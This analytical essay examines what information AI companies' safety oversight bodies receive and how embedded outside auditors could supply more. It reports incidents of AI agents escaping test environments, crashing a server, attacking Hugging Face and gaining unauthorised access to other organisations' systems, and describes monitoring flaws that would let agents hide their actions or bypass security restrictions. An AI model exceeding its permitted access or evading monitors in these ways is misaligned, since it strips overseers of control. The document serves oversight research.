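Ignorance is a good explanation for what happened in May, when nobody recognised the warning, but a weaker one for the following weeks. By 27 June staff had noticed suspicious behaviour, found its source and decided to let it continue. By 7 July agents had crashed a server and OpenAI had decided to continue testing. Management still didn't understand the extent of the problem, but it was making decisions about problems it knew existed, and an outsider could have questioned those decisions. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

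It isn't clear how far up the company this information went. If the responders never told the executives, the executives couldn't have included it in their papers. If the executives knew and didn't tell the directors, clause 10 didn't get the information to Kolter. The SSC can't tell these two cases apart. One fix would be a rule that staff must tell the committee whenever an agent gets out of its test environment, whether or not they think it matters. Such a rule would have produced a report even if nobody understood what the message board meant, but it would also have produced many reports of unimportant incidents.

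The SSC's best-documented source of leverage, its power to delay releases, was no use here either. The delays Kolter described happened because management needed the committee's approval to release something. In June and July the danger came from testing and training, and there was no launch to delay. The committee's remit includes "model development", and a broad reading of clause 11 could cover stopping an evaluation. But as far as is publicly known, nobody needed the committee's agreement to resume testing on 7 July. A veto over releases gives the committee a natural occasion to ask questions, but it may have had no such occasion during these eight weeks.

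Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was probably foreseeable and avoidable. This was harder to recognise in June than in September, because a crashed server was presumably one of many problems that week. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026, after someone accidentally left them in environments that weren't closed off.

### What Anthropic's trustees receive

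The LTBT is further from the daily work than the SSC. According to Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the special stock the trust uses to elect directors carries no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the revised prospectus keeps the trust's power over the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to work through the board.

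Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) goes further, reporting that the trust can stop company decisions. This might refer to the trust's veto over certain Risk Reports or to the pressure it can put on directors. If it means a general veto, it is hard to reconcile with the powers described on the prospectus's cover.

Anthropic's trustees have at least one information right that management can't easily take away, because it is in the company's charter. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the trust, says the trustees' special stock entitles them to advance notice of certain key actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.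 The blogger presumes the notice exists so that the trust can get its directors to stop something it dislikes.

Advance notice partly makes up for the slowness of the trust's main power, since replacing directors after a decision doesn't reverse it. But notice of an action doesn't by itself give the trustees evidence on whether it is safe. They could receive timely, accurate notice that a powerful model is about to change hands without learning what the model can do.

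Most of what the trustees learn about risk seems to come through Anthropic's safety policy instead. The company promises to send them its Risk Reports and the internal feedback on them, and it briefs them regularly. This is more than OpenAI's memorandum explicitly promises the SSC. For example, the SSC has no stated right to see what staff thought of management's risk analysis. A trustee who reads the reports and feedback carefully could know a good deal about Anthropic's models.

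However, the trustees hold these two kinds of entitlement on very different terms. Changing the charter takes a formal amendment. The safety policy is voluntary, and the board can change it after merely consulting the trust. Management could therefore propose to send the trustees less, and they could object but not refuse. The timing has already moved against them once, when the policy stopped promising them the report on a model before its deployment. The papers they receive under the policy are closer to a well-established courtesy than to an information right. (OpenAI's contract with its nonprofit falls somewhere in between, because the nonprofit is a party to it and California must hear of material amendments.)

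The trustees also get information informally by giving advice. When the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic said that the trustees advise its board and leadership on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a board more when he wants its advice. Amodei has an obvious reason to keep Bernanke well informed about the economics of AI, where his advice is valuable, but less reason to consult him about a borderline result in a test for dangerous capabilities.

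The trustees' expertise affects what they can do with the papers they get. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined in October 2026. Astrophysicists are used to looking for weak signals in noisy data, which is reasonable preparation for reading evaluations. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees depend on management to explain the facts as well as to supply them.

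Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, together with employees, to overrule the trust. They would try this only in an extraordinary dispute. But the trust's ability to get answers from management depends partly on what it could do if management refused, and it has less leverage if others can override its decisions.

Two documents that would answer many of these questions were not public as of 7 October 2026, according to loops: the agreement that governs the trust and a separate voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party. loops thought the share sale might make them public. If the trustees have a right to question staff or hire advisers, it would probably be in the trust agreement. The voting agreement might restrict how the trust chooses directors.

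### What Anthropic's directors receive

Anthropic's directors are in a stronger legal position than its trustees to get information. Each director can inspect the company's records under Delaware law, and the board also receives the Risk Reports and the feedback on them. The trust can't use the directors' inspection right itself. It could ask a director it had elected to look into something, but whether that director could give it confidential papers might depend on the agreements just mentioned.

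Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the prospectus. They are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, and the trust elected both, if loops's deduction about Liddell is correct. Novartis has to prove to sceptical regulators that its drugs are safe, so Narasimhan should know what a thorough test looks like and how a firm can make a poor one look better. He also has a very large company to run, and Boivie and colleagues' doubts about busy part-time directors apply to a committee of two at least as much as to a full board.

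Management has a strong position on Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board and sits on its nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that committee's work, but Anthropic qualifies for an exemption because the trust controls a majority of the board seats. The trust's power over the board is meant to make the company more accountable, but the resulting exemption lets an executive help choose directors and shape how the board works. As chair, Amodei is also well placed to influence what the directors discuss and for how long.

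The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's four seats in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. In principle, Dario Amodei could have proposed a change to the safety policy and passed it with his casting vote, even if every director the trust had elected opposed it. There is no sign that anything like this happened, but for at least four months those three directors could not have blocked a change without a fourth vote, however well informed they were.

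Employees could tell directors or trustees about things that management leaves out. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three ways for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the safety policy. The anonymous channel is the most promising for a veto body, but if its reports go to an executive, the directors still rely on management to pass them on. OpenAI's memorandum describes no employee channel to the SSC, though the company may have set one up separately.

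Anthropic's external reviewers examine Risk Reports written by company staff. The company has also agreed to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company for a time. OpenAI's SSC has no auditor of its own under the memorandum.

### The two companies compared

Anthropic's trust and board have separate columns because the trust is more independent but the board has most of the power. The entries for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) describe its published terms and its staffing as of September 2026.

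| | OpenAI: SSC | Anthropic: LTBT | Anthropic: board, including its safety and risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can halt releases and require other safeguards; scope over policy changes unclear | Elects and removes a majority of directors; must be consulted on policy changes; can veto some Risk Reports | Approves or rejects policy changes |
| Information right | Chair gets what the business's directors get; members who are also directors of the business can inspect its records | Advance notice of certain key actions under the charter; Risk Reports and staff feedback under a voluntary policy | Directors can inspect company records; Risk Reports and staff feedback under a voluntary policy |
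| Staff | None publicly known; the nonprofit can require the business to lend people | Unclear | Unclear |
| Auditor | None of its own under the memorandum | External reviewers check Risk Reports written by the company | External reviewers check Risk Reports written by the company |
| Employee channel | None in the memorandum | Company channels, one of them anonymous; unclear whether reports reach the trustees | Company channels, one of them anonymous; unclear whether reports reach the directors |

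## What would staff of its own add?

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are part-time, and the committee has no publicly known staff. If each of four members gave it twelve hours a month, they would together put in 576 hours a year, about a third of one full-time job, and meetings would use up much of that. Full-time staff could read the records on which management's papers are based, pursue a question between meetings and repeat an analysis that looked doubtful. How much they would help depends on who employs them and what they can access.

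### What members miss without staff

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch, and engineers had spent much of the flight trying to estimate the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how much of their analysis was lost as it passed up NASA's hierarchy. The engineers' first briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers running the mission heard a three-minute version. One slide had the reassuring title "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism", but its last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests behind the damage estimates. (Later analysis put the foam at about 400 times the size of the test pieces, not 640.) A technical reader with an afternoon to study the slide would probably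 have noticed that the tests were almost no guide to a piece that large.

Staff who follow a subject from one meeting to the next can also notice when an issue stops appearing in the papers. Two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, foam came off and hit one of the boosters. The review before Columbia's launch didn't discuss the strike. Someone who kept a list of unsolved problems would have had reason to ask why. At OpenAI, such a person might have heard about the suspicious agents in June 2026 and asked about them again before the company resumed testing in July.

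Staff with access to a laboratory can also run tests that nobody has tried. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that in a strong safety culture, NASA's safety experts would have had the authority to test how hard a blow the wing's front edge could take. The investigators ran that test after the accident, and the foam knocked a large hole in a panel. A veto body's staff could rerun a test for dangerous capabilities with better prompts, or reread a sample of the answers that the company's testers had marked as harmless.

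### Who employs the experts

Companies, drug trials and NASA have all given overseers expert help, on very different terms.

| | Who chooses them | Who pays them | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers to a listed company's audit committee | The committee | The company, as much as the committee thinks appropriate | The committee |
| Statistician who reports to a drug trial's data monitoring committee | Usually the trial's sponsor, often the drug's maker | The sponsor | Usually the sponsor |
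| NASA's shuttle safety staff in 2003 | NASA | Largely the Shuttle programme, whose work they reviewed | NASA, though the programme could also buy less of their work |

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301, now part of *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the US Code, lets the audit committee hire independent lawyers and other advisers whenever it thinks it needs them. The committee sets the budget, so management can't stop an inquiry by refusing to pay for it. The *Final Rule* from the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, made these terms a condition of listing and made the committee responsible for selecting and overseeing the company's outside accountant.

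It is hard to say how much the power to hire advisers has achieved. The Act changed several things at once, so improvements in company accounts after 2002 could have had other causes. Ravina and Sapienza's finding that audit committee members profited more from their trades than other independent directors comes almost entirely from earlier years.

An adviser starts work only after the committee decides to ask a question. Boeing is a listed company, so its audit committee could hire advisers throughout the 737 MAX crisis, but the directors still postponed their own investigation. Permanent staff might have raised the question without waiting for the directors to become suspicious.

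Section 301 also won't apply to the bodies that need it most at the AI companies. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, it will cover the audit committee, but not the board's safety and risk committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). OpenAI's memorandum with California requires the business to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, although Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that one exists. If OpenAI also sells shares to the public, that committee will gain the power to hire advisers, but the SSC won't, because it belongs to the nonprofit. Both companies could easily copy section 301's wording into the documents that govern their safety bodies.

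Cost is a weak objection to hiring independent staff at OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit's stake in the business is worth close to $200 billion, and the nonprofit plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Ten specialists at $1 million each would take at most 1% of that spending. The LTBT would presumably need Anthropic's money, so a rule letting the trustees set their staff budget would matter more there.

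### The statistician in a drug trial

During a large drug trial, a data monitoring committee of outside experts regularly reviews the results so far and advises the sponsor whether to continue. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, so the committee has less formal power than the SSC. But the committee normally sees how patients on the new drug are doing compared with the others. The sponsor normally doesn't see this comparison, so its managers can't slant it.

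Traditionally, the statistician who had designed the trial prepared that comparison. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the American drug regulator, prefers a statistician from outside the sponsor who plays no part in running the trial, mainly to keep the results from the sponsor. If the sponsor wants to change what the trial measures halfway through, a statistician who knows the results so far could influence that decision, even by a facial expression. Using an outside statistician should also make it harder for sponsors to mislead committees, though that was not the main purpose.

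The working arrangements are close to what a veto body would need. The FDA recommends that the statistician have enough access to the data to run further analyses when the committee asks for them or the results suggest them. CTTI, a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, recommends that the lead statistician attend every committee meeting and that the committee's charter provide a way for the statistician and the committee to communicate between meetings.

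Ellenberg (2012) reports in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* that most industry-sponsored trials have adopted the independent statistician model and that it has worked well for many of them. The independent statistician may, however, know the trial less well than the statistician who designed it. The FDA also concedes in its guidance that the older arrangement "worked well, for the most part". These judgements are based on experience, so they support independent analysis but don't show how much better it is.

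Cost and a shortage of people are more serious objections in clinical trials than at OpenAI's nonprofit. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, a systematic review, finds broad agreement that independent statisticians should do the interim analyses. But it also finds reports that some researchers accept the sponsor's own statisticians because money is limited and experienced people are scarce. According to RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes*, the drug makers' trade association argued that independent statisticians may be unnecessary in early trials. A veto body could make a similar compromise by having its staff check only the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage.

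Independent analysis doesn't help a committee much if it can't discuss the analysis freely. Ellenberg describes the Women's Health Initiative, a set of trials run by a US government institute. The institute's representatives saw the interim results, attended the monitoring committee's sessions and wouldn't let it discuss its recommendations without them. At times they also pressed it about what to recommend. Experts who relied on government research grants had a reason to give way. The institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions. An AI veto body could hold private sessions at no cost, before it hired staff.

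### NASA's safety offices

NASA's safety offices, at headquarters and at its space centres, depended for decades on the programmes they were supposed to check. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to human spaceflight. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. In 1990 government auditors found that the centres' safety offices still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003.

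The Shuttle programme bought safety work from the centres, so the amount of safety work depended on the programme's budget. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one manager represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on shuttle safety. He also ran a pre-launch review for headquarters that was supposed to be independent but partly assessed his own work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that safety staff had to choose between rubber-stamping the programme's analysis and arguing against people who almost always had more information and better means of analysing it. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam during Columbia's last flight but were largely silent.

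Nobody can prove that independent funding would have saved Columbia. The investigators also blamed overconfidence, schedule pressure and years of flights on which foam strikes had done no fatal damage, and independent staff could have shared that complacency. Still, three reviews over seventeen years found essentially the same dependence, so hindsight alone is unlikely to explain the finding.

For comparison, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked at the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded organisation that independently checks whether rockets are ready for US Air Force launches. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and faced no cost or schedule pressure. Rockets launched with its help failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures come from the corporation's own briefing, and the two groups of launches may have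 differed in other ways, so they probably exaggerate how much the checking achieved.

Another common objection to permanent staff is that they come to think like the managers they deal with every day. Several practices of the US Navy's reactor programme, which had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, may help prevent this. Its director serves for at least eight years, which should make him harder to pressure. Key headquarters staff rotate through field posts. Leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if nobody dissents, management has to make the critical case itself. This record doesn't show which of these practices mattered, but a small veto body could copy most of them.

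The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would grant exceptions to technical standards. At the time, NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted exceptions for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those exceptions had not been reviewed in ten years. An AI company's safety policy could accumulate exceptions in the same way, and a part-time committee that approved them one at a time would have trouble keeping track of them. The proposed NASA authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, whereas OpenAI's own responders made that decision in June 2026.

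### Permanent staff for a board

In 2019 the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon proposed "Board 3.0". They argued that part-time independent directors know too little to judge a company's strategy. They wanted to add some directors who would spend much more time on the job and have support from analysts inside the company. They took the idea from private equity firms, whose representatives on a company's board can ask a team at the firm to study the business.

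Gilson and Gordon's proposal was largely untested in listed companies when they made it, and its financial rewards for directors suit a safety body badly. Private equity directors work hard partly because they make money when the company does well, but similar rewards would give a safety committee's members a financial stake in releasing models. A safety body could more easily adopt the proposal's use of analysts, as long as their pay doesn't depend on the share price either.

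*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a more familiar role, the internal auditor. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board on whether its risk management and controls work as intended. They could check, for example, whether the monitoring a company describes is switched on, which might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. They wouldn't necessarily judge whether a model is dangerous.

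Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. It may also duplicate work that safety teams and outside evaluators already do, so Schuett proposes coordinating the different checks. Staff can also repeat a few tests, chosen after management has finished testing, which takes much less work than repeating them all.

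AI companies have shown little public sign of taking up the idea. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what auditors should cover, how much technical information they need and how often they should report. It suggests that internal audit could help companies meet their responsibilities under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which may give them a reason to try it. At OpenAI, though, an internal auditor who reported to the business's board would help the SSC only if the committee also received the reports.

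More monitoring can also make a board worse at other things. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) studied boards on which most independent directors sat on at least two of the committees that oversee accounts, pay and appointments. These boards were better at holding chief executives to account, but their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less. One likely reason is that directors who spend more time monitoring have less time to advise. Staff would ease that problem, and a safety committee has no acquisitions to advise on anyway. Another likely reason is that a closely watched chief executive tells directors less, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. Staff could make this worse if the body relies on management's goodwill for its information.

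### Borrowed staff and access to records

The SSC might be able to borrow evaluators from OpenAI's business under clause 13 of the memorandum. Borrowed staff would know the company's systems and where it keeps its records, which outsiders could take months to learn. But their careers would still depend on management, which would put them in much the same position as NASA's safety staff. Even an honest evaluator might soften a criticism under those conditions.

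A small permanent staff could choose the borrowed evaluators, decide what they test and report the results to the committee. This would combine inside knowledge with some independence. The committee would also need a say in the evaluators' appraisals, and a promise that the evaluators wouldn't lose their old jobs because of their findings.

Staff who can't demand records or run tests would add much less. They could read management's paper more carefully and suggest better questions, but management could decline to answer. Management could also loosen its own tests to offset such a weak check, as in the earlier worked example. Loosening them would be much harder if staff could choose any record to examine after the tests were over.

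The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia had good leadership and the right expertise, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. They asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the wing was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. A veto body that can bargain for only one thing at first should therefore probably ask for access to records and tests. Its members could make some use of that access before they had staff.

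## Can outside auditors supply what management leaves out?

A veto body that can't inspect records and run tests itself could rely on outsiders who can. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began to let independent evaluators work inside the company. How much such an audit can tell a veto body depends on five questions:

- Who commissions it?
- Who sets its scope?
- What may the auditors inspect?
- Whom may they interview?
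- Who receives the report before anyone censors it?

In the earlier invented example, a developer's model gave dangerous help in week five of its biological-weapons tests. If management hires an expert to check the quality of the first two weeks of testing, she could do excellent work and never hear about week five. If her contract covers all six weeks but she may interview only people management picks, she has to hope that the written records are complete. If she finds the week-five result but reports to the head of testing, the veto body may still get only a line about it on page 40.

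### From testing models to working inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly sent prompts to a model over the internet and studied its answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. OpenAI also gave METR a version of the model without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw written reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published text.

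Outside testers may also be unable to check the version that goes on sale. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with that model's safeguards before launch. The British government's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

Testing a model from outside also reveals little about how a company uses and monitors it internally, where the trouble that led to the Hugging Face attack began. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for assessments in which independent evaluators get roughly the access that an employee doing similar work would have, usually on the company's premises. According to the paper, the first took place in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat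 part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses. Even a perfectly candid management couldn't have reported these to its board, so such an audit can reveal what management doesn't know as well as what it conceals.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how the agents had behaved. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site at OpenAI, and the company then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

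That was very little time for the amount of material, which Not For Private Gain puts at more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged among roughly 1,200 agents. If all three investigators had spent six eight-hour days only reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They instead handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, wrote afterwards that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

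Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators did publish an account of the attack that OpenAI's management hadn't written. It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which was to oversee the company's own investigation, had any say over this one.

METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes several new vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched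 every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose what it had redacted. If the full report went no further than management, the SSC would have learned about the holes in the monitoring only from the public summary or from whatever management chose to add. The committee might then have been hardly better informed, even though the evaluators had done their job well.

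### What OpenAI agreed to in November

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who he said were key to verifying that AI companies follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part. The table gives their main tasks. OpenAI may redact confidential information from what they publish.

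| Assessor | What it examines | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards | The public |
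| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are good enough | The SSC in full; the public with cuts |

OpenAI controls much of the scope of METR's assessment. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run, which OpenAI conceded in a footnote was less than METR had proposed. According to the blogger thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A broader check of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about what it will cover. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If this allegation from the lawsuit is roughly right, an assessor confined to one training run could miss most of those incidents.

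Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will see some unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that monitors have flagged. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Some such exceptions are probably unavoidable, but the one for intellectual property could cover almost anything valuable in an AI company.

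*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, starting in early December. Transluce's staff may read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also have many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to the access an employee would have.

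Transluce will publish what it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. This may be one of the most useful terms in the agreement, because the SSC can use the declined requests to see what information it is missing and ask management for it.

The terms on interviews are stricter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* explains that if anyone else approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. A worried employee who isn't on the list therefore can't count on a confidential talk with the assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

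Von Arx also noted that no assessor can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Doubts appear more often in such messages than in formal documents, which tend to record what a company decided. For example, if anyone at OpenAI disagreed with the advice in June 2026 to let the suspicious evaluation continue, an outsider would be most likely to find out from an internal chat.

Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is partly sensible, because an assessor who published unchecked rumors would be repeating the mistake Sutskever made in his 2023 memo. But some of what employees know is a matter of judgement. If an engineer says she doesn't trust a test, Apollo may be able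 to rerun the test, but it can't independently establish her opinion.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Most critics measure these terms against Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called it "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. He had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such work went in practice, though he also had reason to be angry with OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said he had watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

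Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI have the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire works mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. He is still glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when no one was forcing it to.

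OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. It told the broadcaster NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to interview people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

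Nobody has agreed on a standard, but there are several proposals. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework that defines four levels of assurance an audit can provide. The framework comes from AVERI, an auditing group that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for credible evaluations, which Transluce will use to report how it worked at OpenAI. Even without an agreed standard, it is clear that a list of approved interviewees gives auditors less access than employees have. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, with no standard to follow.

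OpenAI's better argument for limiting auditors' access is that it needs to protect trade secrets. METR works inside both companies, and a researcher can't forget what she saw at one when she visits the other. Charnock and colleagues list measures that reduce this risk without removing it, such as vetting evaluators, supervising them and making them wait before they work for a competitor. A company that admitted outsiders without limits would be careless, partly because some of its secrets could help people misuse its models.

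### Anthropic's programme

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and press reports. They have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, which is close to the opposite of OpenAI's approved list.

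METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may cut only narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly dispute a cut without revealing what was removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

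Companies often have lawyers investigate a serious incident, and much of what the lawyers write is then privileged. If Anthropic did this after an accident, the exception for privileged information might keep METR from reading the most thorough account of what went wrong. There is no sign that Anthropic intends to use the exception this way, and any company would find it hard to give up the confidentiality of its legal advice.

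Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The specialist reviewer therefore has the weakest rights on one of the dangers that a veto body would most want to understand.

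Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. In his view, six people with employee-level access would each receive as many documents as an employee does, and would spend most of their time keeping up with them.

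As Krell says, six people can't check everything, but METR could look closely at a few things that it chose without warning. In the worked example of management's tests, a limited check was most useful when management couldn't plan around it. Bank examiners have another advantage that METR couldn't get by hiring more staff, because the bank doesn't choose them and can't send them away.

### Who gets the uncensored findings

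Transluce has the clearest promise that the SSC will receive its complete findings, including whatever OpenAI cuts from the public version and the results on internal-only models, which Transluce may not publish at all. If Transluce's contact at OpenAI and the executives don't settle a dispute over access or redactions, Transluce can take it directly to the committee. The committee can delay releases, which gives it some leverage to get the dispute resolved.

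This is a real improvement on the summer's arrangements, with little disadvantage to OpenAI. The reasons for keeping findings from the public hardly apply to a committee that works in confidence. Its members can read about a trade secret or a dangerous weakness without the information reaching a competitor. They can also hear an engineer's unconfirmed opinion of a test and make their own enquiries. It is less clear whether the SSC also receives unredacted findings from Apollo and METR. If it doesn't, management would need a reason other than secrecy for withholding them.

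Even an uncensored report can contain only what the auditors were able to see. OpenAI decides which documents Transluce gets, and the six-week assessment covers the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, but not other risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would be close to the SSC's own work, because it could show the committee what information management had when it recommended a release.

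At Anthropic, the published terms deal mainly with what METR may tell the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can read the public reports, and they may not miss much because the permitted redactions are narrow. But public reports take time to write, and an evaluator who finds a serious problem the week before a vote needs a way to tell the directors that week. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a senior employee handle findings first, and that serious or unresolved concerns go on to a body such as the SSC or the LTBT. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as serious, and OpenAI's staff got that wrong in June. Sending every report to management and the veto body at the same time would remove the need for that decision.

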